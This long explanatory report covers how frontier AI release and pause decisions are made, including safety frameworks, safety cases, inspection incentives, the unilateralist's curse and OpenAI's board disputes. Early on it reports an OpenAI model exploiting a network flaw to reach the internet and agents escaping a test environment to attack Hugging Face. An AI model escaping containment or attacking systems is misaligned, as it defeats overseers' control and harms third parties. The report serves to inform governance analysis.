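# Deciding whether to release or pause frontier AI when the parties disagree

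## What is being decided, and who can say yes or no

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, and one with knowledge of laboratory biology can speed up work on cures or weapons. Some researchers also fear that a capable enough model could escape its developer's control. Before each step with a new model, someone has to decide whether to go ahead, go ahead within limits, or wait. Company leaders, their safety staff, boards, outside testers, governments and rival companies often disagree about which to choose. They argue largely about safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harm, such as filters, limits on access, monitoring and protection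 against theft.

### Five decisions, and which ones a developer can take back

A developer makes up to five decisions about a model. It decides whether to start a training run and whether to let its own employees use the model. It then decides whether to give the model only to selected users or with some capabilities blocked (a restricted release), and whether to offer it to the public or to any paying customer (a general release). Later, it can decide to withdraw the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides its work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

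A pause in training is easy to reverse because the company loses time but keeps the model it had. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

A later decision to pause a model can't undo what the model has already done. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's promises to state attorneys general, says that around 700 agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were behind it. The attack came out of internal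 testing, so deciding not to release the models would not have prevented it.

Most commercial models run on the company's servers, where users send requests and receive answers, so the company can restrict or end access. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, want developers to commit in advance to the circumstances in which they would "roll forward" or "roll back" each form of access. Rolling back works, but it hurts customers who have built on the model, and nobody can retract the answers the model has already given.

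A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that a training run produces. Anyone who has them can run the model with matching software and enough computing power. They can also copy the weights, share them, and retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer's filters and monitors run on its own servers, so they don't cover these copies, and the developer can't shut the copies down. Kembery and Reed add that the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and so learns less about new dangers. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, which is why companies count security among their safeguards.

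### Who can block, and who can only persuade

Some parties can block a decision under the law or the company's own rules, while everyone else has only influence, though it may be considerable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the safety policies of twelve developers and found that executives typically make the final decision. The decision-maker is "Leadership" at OpenAI and, in the version of Anthropic's policy that they scored, was the chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer.

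| Party | Decisions on which it has a say | Power to block | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and senior management | All five | Yes, at almost every company | Can seek advice or go without it |
| Safety staff | Those for which company policy requires a review | Seldom; they mostly recommend | Write the reports on which others decide |
| Board | Mainly releases | At a few companies, OpenAI and the South Korean firm Naver among them | Questions and requests for data |
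| Outside testers | Mainly releases, when the company invites them | None | Findings about the model and its safeguards |
| Governments | Releases and, under California's law, internal use as well | Only where a law or an order grants it | Reporting duties and fines |
| Rival companies | None directly | None | Their releases change what caution can achieve |

OpenAI's arrangements combine the two. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which management can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, on terms negotiated by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee has been able to order extra safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in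 the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that many other times it had asked for information before its final review, and waiting for that information had delayed the release.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much on its own. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that staff support their oversight. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, who did not also sit on the board of the company under it. The Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He has worked at CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment reduces the overlap between the boards, but the committee still has to learn of a problem in time to act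 on it.

The two laws that Stelling and colleagues describe work mostly through disclosure. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give their safety policies to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Neither duty resembles a nuclear licence, which the regulator withholds until it is satisfied. OpenAI (2026) responded to these laws with a separate Frontier Governance Framework and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain objects that the legal penalties attach to the new document, which it considers weaker than the Preparedness Framework.

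Several policies let a developer take its rivals' actions into account, although rivals have no vote in the decision. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it announces the change, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses of this kind tie each company's standard to the others', so that one company's lapse lowers the baseline for all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the opposite concern, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors are less careful.

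### From a capability threshold to a decision

In most company safety policies, the developer names a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and commits to adding safeguards or stopping when a model reaches it. The research organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies published at the time. Eleven included measures to protect model weights, eight set conditions for halting a release, and seven set conditions for halting development.

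OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow. The company first works out how a model could lead to "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and then sets thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "High" if, among other things, it can run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. Before release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using the best available tools, because a determined attacker would strip away refusals. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results in a Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs closer study. The group weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so a test score alone doesn't settle the matter.

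If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways the harm could occur. For each one, they choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and the level it must reach. A Safeguards Report describes all this and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other terms, such as stronger protections, but management makes the decision. A High model needs its safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical", the level above, also needs them during development.

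### Safety cases

A policy of this kind applies to every model a company makes, while a safety case concerns one model in one setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

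One sketch of a safety case has four parts. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope is the setting in which the argument holds, here a model open to anyone with a free online account. The developer must write a new case once further training or better tools push the model past a stated margin. The argument might be that the model cannot do the dangerous thing or, for a more capable model, that the safeguards would stop it. The evidence consists of test results, expert consultations and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

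A team at the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it for flaws, and the result goes to the decision-maker, who may be management, the board or a regulator. In the nuclear industry, the regulator must approve a safety case before licensing a plant. At an AI company, the writer, reviewer and decision-maker may all have the same employer, in which case the review is only as independent as the company allows. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, and that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its judgements about whether the protections suffice.

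A safety case can help people who disagree because it breaks "it's safe" into separate claims. An objector can accept the estimate of the risk, reject the evidence for one filter, and say which test would change her mind. Buhl and colleagues concede that critics in other industries have said safety cases create false assurance, that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, and that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable one for much more dangerous models.

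### What outsiders can check

In an assessment revised in 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Scores for outside verification were poor even by that standard, and no company scored above 25% for outside verification of its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 reached 25% because they described a process for outside checks, but both kept the choice of whether to use it. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and if good ones are available.

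The promises on audits looked somewhat better. G42 promised an audit every year. Anthropic promised one roughly every year, but only to check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards work. None of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A more basic gap is that no company stated a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards should block). Even a tester with full access would have had no figure to test against. As Stelling and colleagues stress, these scores describe documents, and a company may do more or less in practice than it has put in writing.

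### Conditions before release and promises for afterwards

Permission to go ahead can depend on something the developer has already done or on something it says it will do. OpenAI's rule for High models is of the first kind. The safeguards must be in place, and the Safety Advisory Group must have judged them, before anyone outside the company gets the model. Anyone who doubts the safeguards can, at least in principle, ask for the test results before release.

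When a developer promises to add a safeguard later, the work goes ahead without it. In April 2025 OpenAI had no safeguard standards for models at the Critical level, but it kept developing models and said it expected to update its policy before any of them reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that by September 2026 OpenAI had classed its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity without having updated the policy. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the policy, and it did put special protections around Astra. But anyone who relied on the earlier assurance could not have known when they accepted it what those protections would be.

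### Four grounds of disagreement

People who oppose the same decision can do so for unrelated reasons, and an answer to one of them may leave the others unmoved.

The parties may disagree about how large the risk is. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Two careful people can therefore read the same results and disagree about the danger. The parties also lack a common measure of risk. Stelling and colleagues found no company that expressed the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity.

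The parties may also agree about the danger but disagree about whether the safeguard is sufficient. This is the most technical of the disputes and the one testing can do most to settle. Testers can check whether a filter stops a skilled attacker, though a failed attack today is weaker evidence about attacks next month.

Doubts about whether the company will keep its promises are harder to resolve by testing, because they concern its future conduct. Sceptics can point to xAI, whose draft policy in February 2025 included a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. By August, xAI had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in much of the text. Stelling and colleagues allow that such changes can reflect learning, but without a published reason, an outsider can't tell whether the company learned something or was backing away from its commitments.

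The remaining dispute is about the harm delay does. Kembery and Reed name three harms from restricting access too tightly: safety researchers get to study the model later, the public goes without valuable uses, and fewer people keep making the decisions about advanced AI. OpenAI's new monitoring also added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI says that its stricter requirements slow its releases. Someone who objects to a pause for these reasons may accept the safeguards themselves, and a better test of them won't change her mind unless it also shortens the delay.

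## When a promised safeguard can change an objector's answer

A board member or an official may accept that a proposed safeguard would deal with a danger but still refuse to approve the release because she doubts the developer will put the safeguard in place. A short calculation shows what could change her answer. Its numbers are hypothetical and serve only to show which quantities matter and how much.

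The objector gains 10 units from the release. She expects to lose 40 if the safeguard is missing and nothing if it works, and she gives the developer a 0.5 chance of keeping its promise. If she approves on the promise alone, her expected value is 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −10. If she refuses, nothing happens, which she values at 0, so she refuses. With these stakes, she would refuse whenever she put the chance of delivery below 0.75, even if she thought the developer honest.

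### What a check before release adds

Suppose that someone now inspects the model before release. The inspector catches a missing safeguard with probability d and then blocks the release. Half the time the safeguard is there, and the objector gets her 10. If it is missing and the inspector notices, there is no release and she gets 0. If the inspector overlooks the gap, she gets the benefit of 10 along with the loss of 40, which comes to −30. Approval is then worth

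0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 − d) × (−30)

which is positive when d exceeds 2/3. With an inspector who catches nine missing safeguards in ten, it equals 3.5, and the objector says yes. She trusts the developer no more than she did before.

The whole gain comes from the inspector's power to block the release. If the release goes ahead whatever the inspector reports, approval is worth −10 again, however good the inspection was. Outside testers at AI companies mostly can't block a release, so their findings help an objector only if someone who can has agreed to act on them. Inspectors also sometimes fail safeguards that work. If they fail one working safeguard in five, approval at d = 0.9 is worth 2.5 instead of 3.5. The developer minds this more than the objector does, because it kept its promise and still can't release.

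The closest thing to a measurement of the 0.5 is a study of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

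Treated as chances of delivery, these scores lead to very different answers. At 53%, the inspector has to catch about 62% of missing safeguards for the objector to approve, and at 17%, about 93%. At 83%, the objector would approve with no inspection at all. But the scores are only rough estimates of those chances. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public, so some of the promises scored zero may have been kept. They also found that the commitments were often vaguely worded, and they recommend that a promise state its goal and the evidence that would show success. Vague wording affects d directly, since an inspector can't catch a missing safeguard if nobody has said what would count as having one.

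A developer that expects an inspection also has more reason to deliver the safeguard it promised. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on how one party can rely on the reasoning of another that knows more, derives when a false report stops benefiting the party that makes it. Suppose the developer gains 10 if a false report gets through and loses 20 if someone catches it, and that honest and false reports take the same effort to write. Lying has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches 1/3. If the only consequence of being caught is a blocked release, the developer loses nothing by trying, so it can expect to gain from lying unless detection is certain. An inspection therefore deters more when a false claim brings a penalty as well as a blocked release. If the prospect of both raised the chance of delivery from 0.5 to 0.7, the objector could accept an inspector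 who caught only 23% of missing safeguards.

### Delivery and sufficiency

Now suppose that the safeguard leaves an expected loss of 12 even when it works, perhaps because some jailbreaks still get through. A release with the safeguard is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and a release without it is still worth −30. Even an inspector who never missed anything could raise the value of approval only to −1. Checking that the developer delivers the safeguard can't change the objector's answer, because the objector thinks the safeguard is insufficient and would refuse even a developer that kept every promise.

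Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss safety cases. A developer that shows it has followed its own safety policy must also justify that policy by explaining why a model that stays below the chosen thresholds is safe enough to release. An audit of procedures, like the one Anthropic promised, could reassure someone who doubted that the developer would follow its procedures, but not someone who thought the procedures too weak.

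She might change her mind if the developer changed the safeguard or the release. A restricted release might lower the expected loss by more than it lowers the benefit, and a stronger filter might reduce the remaining loss from 12 to 8. A release with the stronger filter would be worth 2 to her. Because that gain is small compared with a possible −30, the inspector would have to catch more than 93% of missing safeguards, a much higher share than if the safeguard were fully effective.

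Testing can also help if the 12 reflects her uncertainty. Suppose she thinks the safeguard leaves a loss of either 4 or 20 with equal probability, for an average of 12. If she could learn which from a trial, and release went ahead only if the loss was 4, the trial would be worth 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3 to her, ignoring any doubt about delivery. The trial would not help an objector who is already sure of the 12, or who expects attackers to find new jailbreaks after it ends.

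### Objectors who can't stop the release

Many objectors can't prevent a release by refusing. Management may overrule them, or a rival may release a similar model. Refusal is then worth less than 0 to the objector, so she has reason to accept a weaker check. With the first set of numbers, a working safeguard leaves no loss. If there is a 0.5 chance that the release goes ahead unchecked after she refuses, refusal is worth 0.5 × (−10) = −5, and approval is better if the inspector catches more than a third of missing safeguards.

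She may even accept a safeguard that she thinks is insufficient. With a remaining loss of 12, approval under a perfect check is worth −1 to her and an unchecked release is worth −16. She does better to approve if she sees more than a 1-in-16 chance that the release will happen without her approval. Her yes may mean that the safeguard persuaded her, or only that she expected to lose. The vote count doesn't show which, though her stated reasons might.

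### Promises about the time after release

Some safeguards can only come later, such as fixing jailbreaks as users find them, and no inspector can confirm beforehand that the developer will deliver them. A developer that looks only at its own costs will deliver if

(chance of getting caught) × (penalty) > cost of delivering

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from Indian data-protection law, also with illustrative figures. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year. The maximum fine is 2.5 billion rupees, and reputational damage would cost another 1 billion. With a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, ignoring the law costs 525 million rupees on average, about five times as much as complying. The company would comply if that chance were anything above roughly 3%. With fines this large, compliance depends mainly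 on whether the regulator has the staff and money to detect breaches.

Penalties for frontier AI are smaller relative to what safeguards are likely to cost. If a safeguard cost $10 million, a single $1 million fine under California's SB 53 wouldn't make it worth delivering, even if detection were certain. The rest of the incentive would have to come from lost customers and a damaged reputation, which depend on the public finding out. The White House commitments had no penalties and, as Wang and colleagues point out, no monitoring system.

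Approval also weakens the objector's bargaining position. Suppose the release is worth 100 to the developer and the safeguard costs 5. Before approval, the developer will gladly spend 5 to get 100. Afterwards it has the 100 whether or not it spends the 5, so the objector needs another way to make it keep its promise. She can threaten to withdraw her approval, but by then customers have built on the model and would suffer too, so the developer may reasonably doubt that she'll do it. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawal achieves very little. US drug regulators face a similar problem when they approve a medicine on condition that its maker finishes a trial later. The problem is worse between states, because no court can readily penalize either side.

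An approval that expires gives the objector back some of her leverage, because the developer has to return for a new one and she can refuse by doing nothing. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch lapses in this way once the model exceeds the stated margins. Releasing in stages has a similar effect, as long as the developer still wants the next stage.

### The unilateralist's curse

How much one objector's answer matters depends on how many others can release or block. Suppose five companies have similar models, any of them can release, and each wrongly judges an unsafe model safe 10% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. If instead five people must all agree before a release, and each wrongly judges a safe model unsafe 10% of the time, the same calculation gives a 41% chance that at least one blocks a safe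 model.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a number of agents who each estimate the value of an initiative with some random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. The most optimistic estimate therefore determines whether the initiative happens, and the more agents there are, the further above the true value that estimate tends to be. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about half.

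In Bostrom and colleagues' account, the problem can arise even if nobody is selfish or biased. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, citing the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions.

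AI companies face both versions. Inside OpenAI, management and the board's safety committee can each stop a release, so another reviewer with a veto would make wrong releases rarer and wrong refusals more common. Across the industry, any company can release on its own, so a pause lasts only as long as the most optimistic company supports it.

The 41% figure is calculated as if the five companies make their mistakes independently. Companies that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong release would fall back to 10%. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives another reason for caution about the formula. When several AI systems might each cause a catastrophe, developers see failed attempts to cause one and respond, which changes the odds for later attempts. Companies can likewise learn from a rival's accident before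 making their own decision.

Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone acts for the common good, which is generous to companies that earn money from releases. If the prospect of revenue raised each company's error rate to 20%, the chance of a wrong release would be 67%.

### Remedies and objections

The simplest remedy is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. Sharing takes time, the information may be dangerous, and people who know the same facts can still disagree. An agent can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone, by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In one version of the calculation by Bostrom and colleagues, a lone agent should act if it estimates the initiative's value at anything above 0, but each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above 1.

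Agents can also keep their own opinions but defer to a law or a majority vote when they act. In 1974, American biologists similarly agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

Deferring to national laws or a vote also has problems. National laws don't solve the problem between countries, because the most permissive country still decides. A vote among those able to act excludes anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop, so it favours optimists. It also excludes the people the decision will affect. A participant who plans to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote that binds the others.

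A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress. Its examples of people who were right to act alone include Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues concede that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. But they argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because it offset too much deference to authority.

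Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is designed to catch the danger. The curse matters more where society has no such protection, and he names future AI as a case that combines rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology. By that reasoning, a company has a stronger case for acting alone when it can still withdraw the model than when it publishes the weights.

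### Majorities, supermajorities and vetoes

Voting rules between the two extremes lead to far fewer mistakes. The table is again based on five decision-makers who err independently, each with a 10% error rate in each direction.

| Votes needed for release | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
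| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

If safe and unsafe models are equally common, requiring four of five votes instead of three is worthwhile only when a wrong release does more than nine times as much harm as a safe release does good. Requiring all five is worthwhile only when it does more than 729 times as much. A simple majority is therefore enough for many decisions that the company can reverse, because reversing them can limit the harm from a mistake. The harm from a wrong release that can't be reversed could easily exceed the nine-fold threshold. All these rules are less reliable when voters share mistakes, and if all five trust the same faulty test, a majority is no safer than one person.

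*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes voting rules along these lines for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. A board with legal authority from Congress would make lower-risk, reversible decisions, such as approving a new way of testing models, by simple majority. More consequential and potentially irreversible decisions, such as using a newly trained model inside the project or resuming training after a pause, would need a supermajority. Technical staff would also have to present a safety case to the board at each set checkpoint.

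Stopping a training run would be much easier than resuming it. Any member of staff could halt a run at once, but extending the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. A mistaken halt of an hour does little harm, so it is safe to let one person order one. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone might abuse this power to sabotage the project, and expects the need for senior approval to limit the damage.

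A company could adopt similar rules for its own board, but they wouldn't bind its rivals. Suppose four of the five companies each required four votes out of five to release a model, and the fifth left the decision to one person with a 10% error rate. The chance that some company released an unsafe model would still be about 10%, almost entirely because of the fifth.

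## OpenAI's board and the approval of releases, 2022 to 2025

People can't make good use of a vote or a veto if they don't know what is going on. In 2022 and 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but they relied largely on him to tell them which products had passed a safety review. They dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within five days. Part of the dispute between Altman and the directors concerned a review board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor.

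### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft ran the computers on which OpenAI developed its models and built those models into its own products, so either company could release a dangerous one to the public. In 2021 the companies set up a joint review process, the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI (2023) explained in a submission for the UK AI Safety Summit that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. The board did not decide whether to train a model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model above the threshold.

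Microsoft described the procedure in its submission to the summit. A model that reached the threshold went to the board before its first release or a later deployment. Staff prepared documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product and could add further safeguards. For the chatbot in its Bing search engine, these included filters and a limit on conversation length.

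Formally, each company could veto the other's releases, but both stood to earn money from approving them. OpenAI's submission didn't give the threshold for requiring approval, so outsiders couldn't tell which models needed it.

The reviews may also have been rough. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave a deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit status that went to trial in 2026. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner also compared making AI models to alchemy, a field with no settled way of testing whether the product is safe.

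OpenAI and Microsoft now each have their own arrangements for reviewing models. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee as the bodies that oversee releases. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a separate review of every flagship model the company added to its Azure OpenAI cloud service. It is unclear whether the joint board has formally ended.

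### Disputed approvals

Microsoft seems to have broken the joint board's rules most clearly in 2022, when it tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the model's release and without the board's approval. The users didn't know, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. If that account is right, the veto failed on the first model it covered because Microsoft already had GPT-4 and could deploy it without approval.

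The complaint that Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed insiders for a book about him. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises her reporting.

Hagey also describes a board meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, lists the episode among the reasons the directors came to distrust him. This is the easiest of the disputes to settle, because the joint board's records would show which enhancements it approved. They can't show whether Altman misled the directors on purpose or was mistaken.

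GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, led to a different kind of dispute. OpenAI announced it on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed him, specifically named GPT-4 Turbo when she made the allegation, in testimony that Sarkari Forms reposted from Business Insider. Murati's evidence is stronger because she was describing something Altman had said to her.

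The joint board had already reviewed GPT-4, so a lawyer might reasonably have concluded that GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper variant, didn't need its own review. The accusation is that no lawyer had concluded this. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and claimed that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Murati's answer doesn't establish Molo's claim, since Altman could have misreported the legal advice even if the review took place.

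Molo also put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Molo's version was true, as Piedmont Exedra noted in its report of the hearing.

OpenAI argued at the trial that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Both points are good reasons to be careful with Molo's account, but weaker reasons to doubt the former directors, who had dismissed Altman before Musk sued. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against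 OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman said about any approval.

### Safety approvals or trust in general

After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It judged that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders cannot see what the firm concluded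 about the disputed approvals.

On the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

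In The Economist, Bret Taylor, the new chair, and director Larry Summers rejected the former directors' claims, pointing out that ChatGPT ran on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to the worry that ChatGPT was dangerous, but it doesn't address Toner's complaint that nobody had told her. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the release. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, 2026), so her evidence needs the same caution as Molo's.

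Much of the case against Altman did not concern releases. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* reports an interview in which Hagey described a year-long struggle over who should sit on the board. Murati had told the directors that Altman's management caused years of dysfunction, in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, went over her head to Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, sent Toner documents on what he regarded as Altman's lies. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about whether she wanted Toner removed. Toner had recently published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

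Most of these reasons for the directors to distrust Altman did not depend on the disputed approvals. The disputes over the approvals concerned a test that Microsoft ran, one wrong statement about paperwork, and an argument about legal advice. Those alone would probably have led the directors to demand better records. None of these complaints depended on the model being dangerous, which fits WilmerHale's conclusion.

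The approvals still help explain why distrust was enough for the board to dismiss Altman. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on management keeping the directors informed, and that the directors doubted they could believe Altman just as the safety stakes were about to rise. A safety review is of little use to directors who can't believe the person reporting its result. The directors could have asked for the documents behind every approval, as Toner did for the GPT-4 enhancements, and had them sent directly to the board. That would have addressed the problem with the approvals, but not the other complaints.

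Some of those who had complained about Altman soon wanted him back or had never wanted him gone, but not because of any new evidence about the approvals. Sutskever voted to dismiss him and quickly recanted. Murati, despite her complaints, wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

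### The committee that replaced the old arrangement

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which gave the directors a source of information besides the chief executive. Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that an advisory group's safety reviews would go to both the executives and the board, and that the board could reverse the executives' decisions.

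Management still set the timetable. In May 2024, safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch. The Sun Journal reported that some of them complained that leaders had set the launch date before anyone knew the results. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. A board's power to reverse a decision is of little use if the tests are too rushed to reveal a reason to do so.

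The board created the Safety and Security Committee the same month. Altman sat on it at first but stepped down later that year, so he no longer has a vote on the body that can overrule his management on safety. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 set out the committee's authority.

### What the attorneys general asked for

OpenAI's restructuring plan put those powers in doubt, because the company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state.

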